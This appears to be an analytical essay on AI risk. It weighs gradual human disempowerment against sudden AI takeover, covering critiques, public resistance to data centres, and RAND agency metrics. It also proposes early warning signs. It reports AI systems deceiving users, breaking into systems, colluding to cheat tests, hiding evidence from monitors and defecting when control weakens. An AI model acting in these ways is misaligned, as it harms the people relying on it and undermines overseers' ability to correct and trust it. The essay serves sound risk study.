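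This reply is a reasonable defence of gradual disempowerment, since people can lose influence to honest machines in peacetime. But it weakens the link to a sudden stage more than it seems to. An influence-seeking system has to hide what it is doing, perhaps for years. If developers can prevent egregious deception, most such systems won't survive long enough to exploit anyone's dependence. Avoiding war also matters more for the sudden stage, because war is one of the shocks that Christiano expects to set off the joint failure. These two protections, which the co-author could treat as side issues, are therefore close to decisive for whether the sudden stage happens.

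The critic did concede that if society ever lost one of the protections, particularly honesty, the feedback loops in the paper would make it difficult to get back. So the slow stage may do little to make AI systems dishonest, but it plausibly makes their dishonesty much harder to correct once people discover it. The critic drew a different practical conclusion, that people should work on the protections directly, since losing them would be disastrous in many other scenarios too.

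A third participant thought an outcome such as gradual disempowerment, or extreme concentration of power with the loss of democracy, was about 40% likely. They put scheming that leads to direct takeover at about 20%, or perhaps 10% if people take precautions. These are personal guesses, and the larger one covers several quite different outcomes. Treating the two as separate risks also leaves out cases where one leads to the other.

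### Davidson's critique

Tom Davidson, a researcher who works on AI takeover and AI-enabled coups, made a broader objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (August 2025). He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in the hands of a few people. He finds the idea useful for thinking about those two risks but doubts that it is an important third risk. He called the post very rough and said it came from a couple of days' thought.

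His economic argument is that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the people who own the capital. If AI systems earn wages, competition among easily copied workers may drive those wages down to subsistence, or governments can tax the wages heavily. Most people could end up poor this way, but a small group would be enormously rich, so humanity as a whole would not be disempowered.

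Davidson reasons similarly about the state. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If alignment works, they will have truthful, superhumanly capable AI assistants that can warn them if they are heading for ruin. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and they will interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power even though researchers have solved technical alignment.

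Jan Kulveit, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that owning property or holding office doesn't reliably give people power. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so a society that lives on dividends and taxes needs the state to keep working for it. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has a real say in how much to collect and how to spend it, as he did in the thirteenth century. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside institutions to serve the institutions, whoever is nominally in charge. Davidson asked why the people in charge wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals.

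Another commenter thought the example of kings supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I was executed after trying to govern against Parliament, James II lost his throne, and Louis XVI was executed in France. After that, British monarchs gave up their remaining powers when asked. The equivalent for AI would be violent takeovers in a few countries, followed by peaceful surrender in the others.

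Both sides made too little of this precedent for the two-stage scenario. Royal power did slip away gradually for long periods, but those periods followed violent ones and depended on people remembering the violence. If AI followed the same course, a sudden stage in one country could bring on a slow stage elsewhere. The history is some evidence that gradual and sudden losses of power make each other more likely, but rather weak evidence for the order Christiano describes, with the slow stage first.

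Another of Davidson's arguments addresses the slow stage more directly. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned, enough to serve people badly but not enough to seek power. He suspects that this middle condition is unstable. Over the several years of the slow stage, people will have millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans. If those systems are aligned enough to make real progress, their successors will be better aligned and make more progress. If they make none, they may be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar threat from power-seeking AI.

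The systems might also fall somewhere in between, not caring about helping with alignment but having no interest in obstructing it. They would collect their reward for research that looks good and make no effort to hide what they were doing. Davidson thinks people would probably notice this and try to fix it, though he allows that it could persist.

If he is right, the slow stage as Christiano describes it may be short, because systems that merely optimize proxies would soon give way to better or worse ones. The slow stage could still lead to a sudden one, but that would depend mainly on whether alignment improved or worsened. If it worsened, society's dependence on the systems would determine how much damage they could do. His argument also depends on having some way to check alignment research. An AI company that judged its automated researchers by a proxy, such as how convincing their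 papers were, would have the city's complaint-count problem in the work where it matters most.

Davidson then tried to make the strongest case against his own view. He imagined a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms selling AI products. In this world, people come to believe that it is fine for AI systems to pursue their own preferences with some of the resources they manage. Truthful AI is unpopular because it makes its users and makers look bad. To compete, people have to deploy systems that keep more than 99% of the value they produce for their own purposes and return only the rest. He found this scenario coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but such large cultural changes still seemed unlikely to him.

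None of the AI systems in that story seek power, and there is no sudden stage. People could waste nearly everything they might have had while every system kept cooperating. So even a strong case for the slow stage isn't automatically a case for the sudden one.

Much of the dispute is about whether coordination gets easier as everyone gets smarter. Davidson assumes that good advice helps. One of the paper's co-authors, commenting on Mowshowitz's article, was unsure, and imagined several small states in an arms race, each with a superhuman AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first, while states with weaker diplomats refused any complicated deal for fear of being cheated. In the second case, countries would keep rushing to automate their armies, and war would be more likely to start while they depended on automated forces.

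### Does lock-in require power-seeking?

A related objection, made in replies to an overview of the main accounts of AI catastrophe, is that proxy failure becomes permanent only if AI seeks power, because people who can't give AI up may still be able to improve it. For example, banning social media would be very hard, but YouTube changed its recommendation system, which had maximized clicks, to also learn from human feedback.

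The objector thought that only one of Clarke's five lock-in mechanisms, active opposition by the AI systems, could plausibly make misaligned AI permanent. They saw no reason, for instance, why short-term incentives and honest disagreement should be worse in several hundred years than now. Captured regulators are mainly a problem with the AI's owners. Another participant agreed that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become locked in. Without power-seeking, proxy failure might deprive people of help with slow, hard-to-measure problems such as improving government, but that would be more of a missed opportunity, like a bad school system.

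However, an AI system might resist correction without wanting power. Suppose several companies sell police software, and cities renew the contracts that cause them the least trouble. Software that happens to make its own faults hard to find will win more renewals. After a few rounds, most cities will have software like this, even if no program or company intended it. Selection will then have produced some of the effects of influence-seeking. A city that understood what was happening could still write a better contract, so this resistance is probably less durable than resistance from a system that can respond to the new contract with a new trick.

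The objection is strong against the claim that proxy failure alone would ruin humanity's long-term future. It is weaker against the link between the stages, because the sudden stage can happen without permanent dependence. If a city needs ten years to rebuild its police force, its condition isn't permanent, but it would still lack a fully rebuilt force if a national crisis came in the fourth year.

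It also suggests that the stages may share a cause. If influence-seeking systems are what keep people from repairing the proxies, they are already making themselves harder to remove during the slow stage. They would then be responsible for part of the dependence that they later exploit. The 50% and the 40% in the multiplication above would not be independent, because a society in which influence-seeking is common would also be more likely to become dependent.

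### Would a capable system need the slow stage?

A sufficiently capable AI system could take over a country that had never depended on it, as Christiano accepts. In *What failure looks like* he writes that the problems are worse when progress is relatively fast, and that a very fast takeoff can be a key risk factor, though he is scared even if people have several years. In his talk he calls broad deployment part of the single most likely route to catastrophe, but says that each step just makes the situation a little worse and that removing almost any one of them would still leave some risk.

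How much worse depends on how capable the systems are. The invented figures below give the chance that a joint attempt at takeover succeeds.

| | People could run essential services | Nobody could |
|---|---|---|
| Weak systems | 0.1% | 1% |
| Intermediate systems | 5% | 40% |
| Overwhelmingly capable systems | 95% | 99% |

Dependence multiplies the danger from weak systems by ten, but the danger stays small. It adds only four points to the danger from overwhelmingly capable systems, which are almost as dangerous without it. It adds the most, 35 points, when systems are of intermediate capability. The slow stage therefore matters more the longer AI stays in that intermediate range and the more dependent people become before it leaves.

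Fast progress could make that period short. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years. The city in the police example would need about three years just to recruit and train new officers. With progress that fast, AI systems might go from being unable to overpower anyone to being able to overpower everyone while most police academies were still open. The result would be closer to a conventional takeover than to Christiano's scenario.

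But fast progress speeds up delegation as well. An organization can hand its work to AI within months if the AI is good enough. Once the staff have left for other jobs, the organization loses much of its ability to go back, even though they still have their skills. Fast progress also gives people less time to find out whether a system is misaligned before they rely on it. So fast progress could shorten the slow stage without removing it.

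Hacking ability makes a long history of delegated access less important to an AI system, but the loss of human backup still matters about as much. A system that can break into defended networks doesn't have to wait for a power company to give it control of the grid. It still has to deal with whatever the company's staff can do without computers, as the hackers in Ukraine did. That would change if systems became capable enough to stop those staff too.

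In practice, it may be impossible to say whether an AI takeover succeeded because people depended on the AIs or because the AIs had superior power. On AXRP, Christiano gave two separate reasons why people couldn't undo the change once they had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI workers. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the workers could clearly stop them. A society that hired that many AI workers would have created both problems with the same decision.

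## Would people notice and resist in time?

In the police example, detectives retire without a strike, people stop filing complaints, and each mayor leaves the problem to the next. Petr Jedlička, who works at the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks real people would fight back. His August 2026 critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, mainly targets *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms. Much of it also applies to Christiano's slow stage, although Christiano expects people to attempt large reforms and fail.

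### Feedback that slows things down

Both accounts rely on positive feedback, in which a change's effects speed it up, as when people stop learning the skills they expect AI to take over. Jedlička objects that the accounts leave out negative feedback, which would slow or reverse the change. For example, residents who lost their jobs to police software might elect a mayor who promised to scrap it.

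He traces the omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts. In a weaker version, society pushes back but technology still has the greater influence. Both versions discuss politics and culture but treat them as interacting systems, which he thinks hides the organized groups that fight over them. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image, in which technology is an open door and people still have to decide whether to walk through it.

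Jedlička then describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. One is interpretation, because people act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, if the public blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, people will be as angry at AI as if it had caused them.

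Beliefs like this can turn into movements. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Today's opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and Hollywood writers won contract rules on AI by striking. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than the textile workers were. But people who earn their living from AI can organize too. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" defending the new order against "anti-AI radicals", with each side defining itself partly by hatred of the other.

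Early institutional choices can last a very long time, as when an 1846 law settled which railway gauge Britain would use. A decision to let anyone download a model might similarly shape the industry for decades. Countries will also react differently. The European Union's worker protections may soften job losses, while China's government can control both deployment and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly around the world.

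His last group of mechanisms is psychological. In one study, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't talk, and the robots comforted them when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions may defend AI. Others may feel that AI is taking away their freedom to choose and fight to get it back, a response that psychologists call reactance.

Several of these mechanisms would deepen dependence. Attachment and early lock-in would both make a system harder to remove, and a loyalist movement would campaign to keep it. Jedlička accepts this, since he is arguing that many paths are possible, not that they end well. The machine-breakers in his historical cases lost, which gives little reason to expect resistance to succeed, but the cases are strong evidence against the idea that people would go along without resisting.

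### A break before the technology arrives

In many accounts, AI reaches a "technological singularity", a point at which it begins to advance explosively, and society changes as a result. Jedlička thinks society could change first, because people who expect the singularity may react so strongly that they alter society and the course of AI before it arrives. He calls this a *social singularity*. The reaction has to be powerful enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protests or regulatory delays alone wouldn't qualify.

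People who believed the prediction of a singularity might then stop it from coming true. But Jedlička also says that people may ignore the warnings, or that a government might crush an uprising and entrench the existing order for decades. He doesn't predict when any of this would happen, since revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them. Events could follow a gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out.

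The idea is hard to test because a social singularity could stop AI, fail to stop it, or strengthen the people who run it, so almost any outcome would fit. Jedlička admits that he hasn't worked out the conditions under which each mechanism would prevail. His argument is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast of smooth decline, but we can't use it to estimate how much to lower the probability of losing control. He also says that AI takeover attempts could happen regardless of the public debate, and that past societies' success at correcting themselves doesn't guarantee future success.

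### Why resistance might fail

People can resist effectively only for a limited time. The city's detectives could have stopped the automation of its police by striking in the year before they retired, but ten years later nobody would notice a strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI-run security forces would prevent a revolution, and Jedlička criticizes it for dismissing the possibility of revolution too quickly. The paper's argument is convincing only once those forces no longer need people who might refuse an order.

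Differences between countries could also work against people who resist. If the public in one country forces its government to slow down and the country falls behind, the countries with the weakest opposition will have more say over what happens next. But a country that kept its human staff might be one of the few places where people were still in charge after a sudden failure elsewhere.

People also have to agree on what they are resisting. This is difficult in the slow stage, because the measured results keep improving. Clarke adds that AI-generated misinformation can work just by scattering the attention of people trying to understand the problem, even if it convinces no one of a falsehood. One group might then campaign about jobs, another about surveillance and a third about electricity bills, each regarding the others as a distraction.

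The most worrying possibility is that resistance works well enough to cause a crisis. In the earlier threshold example, a police system had a 20% chance of defecting successfully and would defect only if the chance was above 30%. If strikes and attacks on data centers raised its chance to 35% for a few weeks, it would defect. It could also defect without any disorder. If protesters persuaded the city to promise to replace the system soon, and this halved the value of cooperating from 30 to 15, the threshold would fall to 15% and the system would defect at its original 20% chance.

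Jedlička mentions in a footnote that a sufficiently advanced AI might foresee social upheavals and trigger them itself. An influence-seeking system could therefore benefit from riots. But if the same protest had happened ten years earlier, while the detectives were still at work, the system's chance of success would have been about 5%, and threatening to replace it would have been fairly safe. Conflict is therefore more dangerous the later it comes, so Jedlička's remark that unrest could erupt after a long quiet period is less comforting than it seems.

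### Can people wait until they see the problem?

Davidson makes the best case for not worrying yet about gradual disempowerment. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is an urgent risk because by the time it is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and powerful AI systems or people will be fighting the response. Gradual disempowerment would happen visibly. He suggests leaving most of the work on it until it starts, when people will understand it much better and have powerful AI to help them deal with it. In the extreme case, where everyone is losing all their power, everyone has a very strong reason to act.

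Davidson also tried to explain why leaders might still fail to act. There could be hundreds of them, counting senior lab staff, officials and company owners. Their lives would remain comfortable, so any losses would seem remote. They might also be unable to trust an agreement. One country's AI would need to inspect a rival's training data and code to check that the rival's AI would keep a promise. The rival would refuse, because nobody had verified that the inspecting AI wouldn't steal secrets. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* added that even willing partners have to agree on how to split the benefits of cooperating, and no split is obviously right. Even so, Davidson thought universal disempowerment unlikely.

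His argument for waiting is reasonable if the problem stays gradual. It is much weaker if the problem can suddenly speed up, because people who wait could face the takeover that he agrees is urgent. They would also need time to rebuild what they had lost. The city would need three years to recruit police, so it would have to start before the system stopped cooperating.

Clarke is very uncertain whether fast or slow change would make it harder for people to respond in time, but leans towards fast change being worse, because institutions move slowly even when people are alarmed. If climate change had done its damage faster, people would probably have acted sooner, but they would have had less time to act. Similarly, if AI changes society too fast, the first warning shot may already be the catastrophe, while if the change is too slow, warning shots may never come, or people may ignore them.

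People might resist in time only if the decline in a country's ability to work without automation falls within a narrow range of speeds. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country can run all its essential services by hand today, and the share it can run by hand falls by the same number of percentage points every year. People become alarmed only if the share falls by more than 10 points in a year, and they then need three more years to halt the decline. Once the share drops below 40%, the country can't recover if its automated systems fail together. Under these assumptions, people act in time only if the share falls by more than 10 but no more than 15 points a year. A slower decline never alarms them, and a faster one takes the share below 40% before they can halt it.

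- At 5 points a year, nobody becomes alarmed, and the country reaches 40% after twelve years.
- At 30 points a year, everyone is alarmed after the first year, but only one year remains.
- Between 10 and 15 points a year, people become alarmed and have time to respond.

If institutions could respond in one year instead of three, the safe range would extend from 15 points to 30. Clarke therefore recommends preparing institutions that are likely to respond well to warning shots. It would also help to have reputable literature describing in advance roughly what early warning shots would look like.

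### What people stopped in 2025 and 2026

Much evidence already supports Jedlička's claim that people will resist. In February 2026, more than 300 people came to a council meeting in New Brunswick, New Jersey, in a room built for 80. The council unanimously blocked a proposed data center that had become public less than two weeks earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *AI Data Center Backlash Goes Local* (2026). Active opposition groups in the United States grew in number from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by March. More than 300 local governments have imposed bans or moratoriums, and in July New York paused state permits for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more.

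Public opinion changed quickly too. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) describes an August poll in which 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home. Americans had been roughly evenly split a year earlier.

Estimates of what this has cost the industry vary a lot. *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (Heatmap News, 2026) covers the year so far, and about half of its total comes from July to September. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites Relae's estimate of $64 billion for those three months, with 16 projects stopped, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of them through formal denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

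But builders have been starting data centers faster than ever. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found that developers began work on 38 gigawatts of capacity in twelve months, twice as much as in the previous twelve. Starts fell by 28% between the spring and the summer, then picked up in October. Nine states, with 41% of planned capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, though most of the pledges affect only projects that haven't started. Data centers probably didn't flip many votes in the November midterms, according to Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026).

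These campaigns show that people can block new data center capacity, especially before construction begins. They are much weaker evidence that people could take work back from AI. The new rules described in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) mostly concern land, water and electricity, so a town could reject a data center and also renew its contract for automated policing. Scarcer computing power might still slow the handover of work to AI, but only if developers can't build somewhere else.

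People inside the industry have objected as well. By Willison's count, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that this is a request to prepare for coordination, not to slow down now. A 2025 statement, which the Center for AI Safety reported had over 50,000 signatories, went further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

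The 2026 letter is good evidence of willingness to slow down, but according to Fortune (2026), it also says that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement that a slowdown may be necessary, but also a competitive situation in which no lab can slow down alone.

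OpenAI did slow down on its own, at least briefly. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it gave as one reason early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and it resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that this left OpenAI's rival Anthropic in a strong position.

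So a company can interrupt development at real cost to itself. But customers kept the models they already had, and no hospital or police force had to manage without one. OpenAI also responded to the danger by delegating more work to models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated investigators that check other models' actions, and reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out of its containment. This may well be the best available way to test the containment, but it also means that the ability to pause safely could eventually depend on the kind of system that people might want to pause.

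Fortune reports that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks in 2026, which shows that a state can interrupt access to a released model. But customers could presumably switch to another model, so the episode is weak evidence about whether they could have gone back to doing the work themselves.

Some users have protested against the withdrawal of AI systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and some described losing it as losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. Users' attachment delayed the withdrawal by about six months, which supports Jedlička's view that such attachment can become a political force. But OpenAI had a newer model to replace it. Removing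 an AI companion without a replacement, or replacing a popular police system with inexperienced officers, would probably meet much stronger opposition.

### Slow institutions and neglected resilience

Another reason to expect enough time is that organizations change slowly, whether or not anyone protests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that AI will affect society only as fast as people and organizations change. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that in a range of fields where errors are dangerous, organizations still use simple, decades-old statistical methods. They have reason to be careful, as a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic showed. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it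 missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people who think superintelligence will easily overcome such obstacles, and they note that some of the industry's harshest critics share that belief. They also disagree with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. They think slowing down can provide valuable time, but resistance can also keep out useful technology, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In their view, institutions need serious reform as well as protection.

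If they are right about the pace, the slow stage will last longer and Davidson's plan to respond later will be more realistic. But the approvals, training and habits that delay a hospital's adoption of AI would also delay its return to working without it. Epic's tool is also a warning, because hospitals were using it before anyone had shown that it worked well there.

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) reports a survey of 386 technology experts. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and key social functions within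 ten years. Respondents also called for institutions to lead the work on resilience.

In the two-stage scenario, resilience would include people who can still close a circuit breaker by hand or investigate a burglary without software. They would help after a failure whether an influence-seeking system, a hacker or a storm had caused it. But there is no obvious group to campaign for keeping them. Neighbors will pack a council meeting to stop a proposed data center, while a city that quietly closes its police academy saves money, and its figures may look better for years.

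## What early warning signs would there be?

The figures a city already collects probably won't show that it is losing control of its automated police, because the system is good at improving figures like the complaint count and the budget. To get a useful warning, the city would have to measure something it doesn't need for the daily running of the service, such as how many burglaries the remaining officers could investigate without software.

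Warning signs could appear in institutions, in groups of AI systems or in single models. An institution's records can show that it depends on AI, but not whether the AI seeks influence. Tests of a model might show that it seeks influence, but not whether a hospital could manage without it. Every sign below also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Who measures it now | Reading that would suggest the transition is near | Innocent cause of the same reading |
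|---|---|---|---|
| **Institutions:** how often people override AI | Individual organizations, if anyone | Overrides almost stop as the decisions become more important | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| **Institutions:** time needed to return to human operation | A few researchers, in small trials | Recovery would take longer than people can go without the service | The workload has grown, or the test was unusually hard |
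| **Groups:** cooperation between agents | AI companies and outside researchers, often afterwards | Agents with unrelated tasks help one another evade oversight | The agents share a task |
| **Groups:** shared errors | Academic researchers, mostly with test questions | AI monitors regularly approve the errors they should catch | The cases are misleading for everyone |
| **Single models:** rule-breaking and concealment | AI companies, government institutes and independent evaluators | A model keeps access that its task doesn't require, and hides the evidence | The model is trying too hard to finish its task |
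| **Single models:** different behaviour in tests | The same groups | A model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is checking | The model treats an unrealistic test as a game |

### Who can still decide?

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure people's loss of control over an institution. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to work out which combinations of people and AI systems have the power to settle a question.

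In this theory, a coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

As an illustration, imagine a committee of five that decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal winning coalition, so the number of these coalitions is

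$$\binom{5}{3} = 10$$

Now suppose that AI systems replace the committee's human members one at a time.

| Members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI system | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 person, 4 AI systems | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The committee always has ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so tracking only their number and size would show no change. Their composition changes unevenly as AI systems replace people. The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. The third removes the last one, and from then on the AI systems can outvote the people on everything.

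Moon and Boudreaux call this route *AI enfranchisement*, because AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part in the decision. If two of the five people leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. The minimal coalitions are smaller but still consist only of humans.

The remaining route, *AI agenda control*, is harder to see. Suppose the committee still consists of five people, but an AI system reads twenty proposals for reforming the police and passes on two, both of which keep the current software. The people cast every vote but cannot choose a different supplier. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route "practically invisible", because people never hear about the options the AI excluded. A city could check for it by having some officials write their own proposals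 before seeing the AI's list. Boudreaux does something similar in private life, setting out ideas before asking a model for its own.

The model also has a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The simplest case is an AI system whose recommendation always becomes the decision. A human dictator would also fit the definition, so the composition of the coalition still matters. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far an institution is from this state, since it may be irreversible.

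The committee could get there sooner than a simple count suggests. If its three AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they are effectively one voter with three votes. That voter always outvotes the two people, so only one minimal coalition is left. An auditor who counted the copies separately would still find ten. To measure the institution correctly, the auditor would have to know how similar the AI systems are.

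In most institutions, it is also harder than in a committee to tell who makes the decisions. A nurse may have the authority to ignore a triage program but only a minute per patient, and two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the nurse or the program decides who gets treated first. The metrics would be most useful for comparing an institution with its own past, as long as the auditors answered such questions the same way each year.

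### Overrides and drills

For everyday use, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is. He puts more weight on trends than on any single reading, because each decision to delegate may make sense on its own.

The override rate is the easiest of these to misread. Suppose that 10% of the arrests a police system recommends are mistaken, and the officers who review them catch 80% of the mistakes. They then override 8% of all recommendations. A few years later they override only 2%. The system may have improved, so that only 2.5% of its recommendations are mistaken and officers still catch 80% of those. Or 10% may still be mistaken, and officers now catch only 20% of them. The share of recommendations that lead to a mistaken arrest is 0.5% in the first case and 8% in the second.

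The city could find out which by planting mistaken recommendations among the real ones, stopping them before anyone got arrested, and counting how many the officers caught. This would take some of the reviewers' time, and a system that could tell the planted cases from the real ones might warn the officers about them.

The time officers take to decide is a similarly ambiguous sign. If they used to spend ten minutes on each case and now spend forty seconds, the review may have become a formality, or the software may have separated out routine cases that need only forty seconds. The scope of a system's authority is easier to observe, but wide authority may just reflect a good record. It can also grow without any one official noticing. For example, if the police, the courts and the social services each give one task to the same system, each department sees only the authority it granted.

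Standard AI evaluations assess a model's capabilities, safety and alignment, but not what happens to human decision-making after an institution adopts the model. RAND is developing "agency audits" to fill this gap.

The most direct sign of dependence would come from a drill in which an institution stopped using AI and recorded how much essential work its staff completed each day. The result would be worrying if recovery took longer than people could safely wait. For example, a hospital might be able to postpone scans for three days but need three weeks to start reading them without AI. A bad result might also have an ordinary cause, such as a flu outbreak during the drill. The small trials of doctors working without AI cover single skills, so they don't give a baseline for a whole hospital.

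### Agents working together

Outsiders have discovered some striking behavior by groups of AI systems. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. After Reuters reported on the wiki, volunteer researchers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered.

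The agents were apparently taking the same test, so trading answers helped them with their assigned task. It would be more worrying if agents working on unrelated tasks shared stolen passwords, or if one agent hid another's misconduct when doing so had nothing to do with its own work.

The public can also learn about such cooperation late. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that OpenAI revealed only on 5 August that its agents had collaborated while planning the hack in early May. It lists the exact nature of the collaboration as an open question. A three-month delay is tolerable when the agents are cheating on a test, but a joint failure of essential services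 could be over in a few days.

Agents might also coordinate without leaving any messages to find, as copies of one model might during a blackout. Researchers could test for this by putting many copies separately through the same simulated crisis and measuring how often they made the same choice. But copies that weren't seeking influence would often make the same choice too, so the choice itself would be better evidence than the rate of agreement.

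### Counting incidents

Incident counts give a rough picture of how individual models behave in ordinary use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for incidents that users had posted on X (formerly Twitter). They collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI and some kind of problem and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model narrowed these to 183,420 possible reports. A stronger model then scored each report out of 9 for evidence of scheming, which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals.

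After duplicates were removed, 698 incidents scored at least 5. Of these, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. None scored 9, and the only 8 went to an agent that published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code. Not all 698 incidents were scheming, because the count includes behaviour that was misaligned but not hidden, or hidden but not misaligned.

Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, possible reports of scheming grew by a factor of only 1.7 and negative posts about AI by 1.3, so greater public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But neither comparison accounts for how much people used AI agents. If use also grew fivefold, the rate of incidents relative to use would hardly have changed.

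The study also depends on a user noticing what happened and posting about it. Most work inside companies would never appear on X, and misconduct that a model hid well wouldn't be reported anywhere. The scoring seems reasonable, since on a sample of 52 posts the scoring model agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other.

Other incident databases rely heavily on news stories, which can take weeks or months to reach them and tend to leave out technical failures. They may also count incidents differently. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), for example, covers the study's nearly 700 cases in a single entry in an international incident monitor. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that nobody was monitoring real-world scheming across all AI models.

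METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a smaller catalogue, gives a clearer idea of what to look for. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, scored each case for overreach and deception. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

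The first agent to erase its logs successfully would therefore be an important sign, but also the one least likely to get into the catalogue. The catalogue also depends on what companies publish. Of its 24 cases from public sources, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models, which may only mean that Anthropic discloses more than its competitors. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

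In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) try to turn such incidents into a public warning scale like those governments use for terrorism. They define seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of an unintended goal that worked in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The scale runs from Level 0, where nobody has observed any of these, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally broken down and corrective measures don't work.

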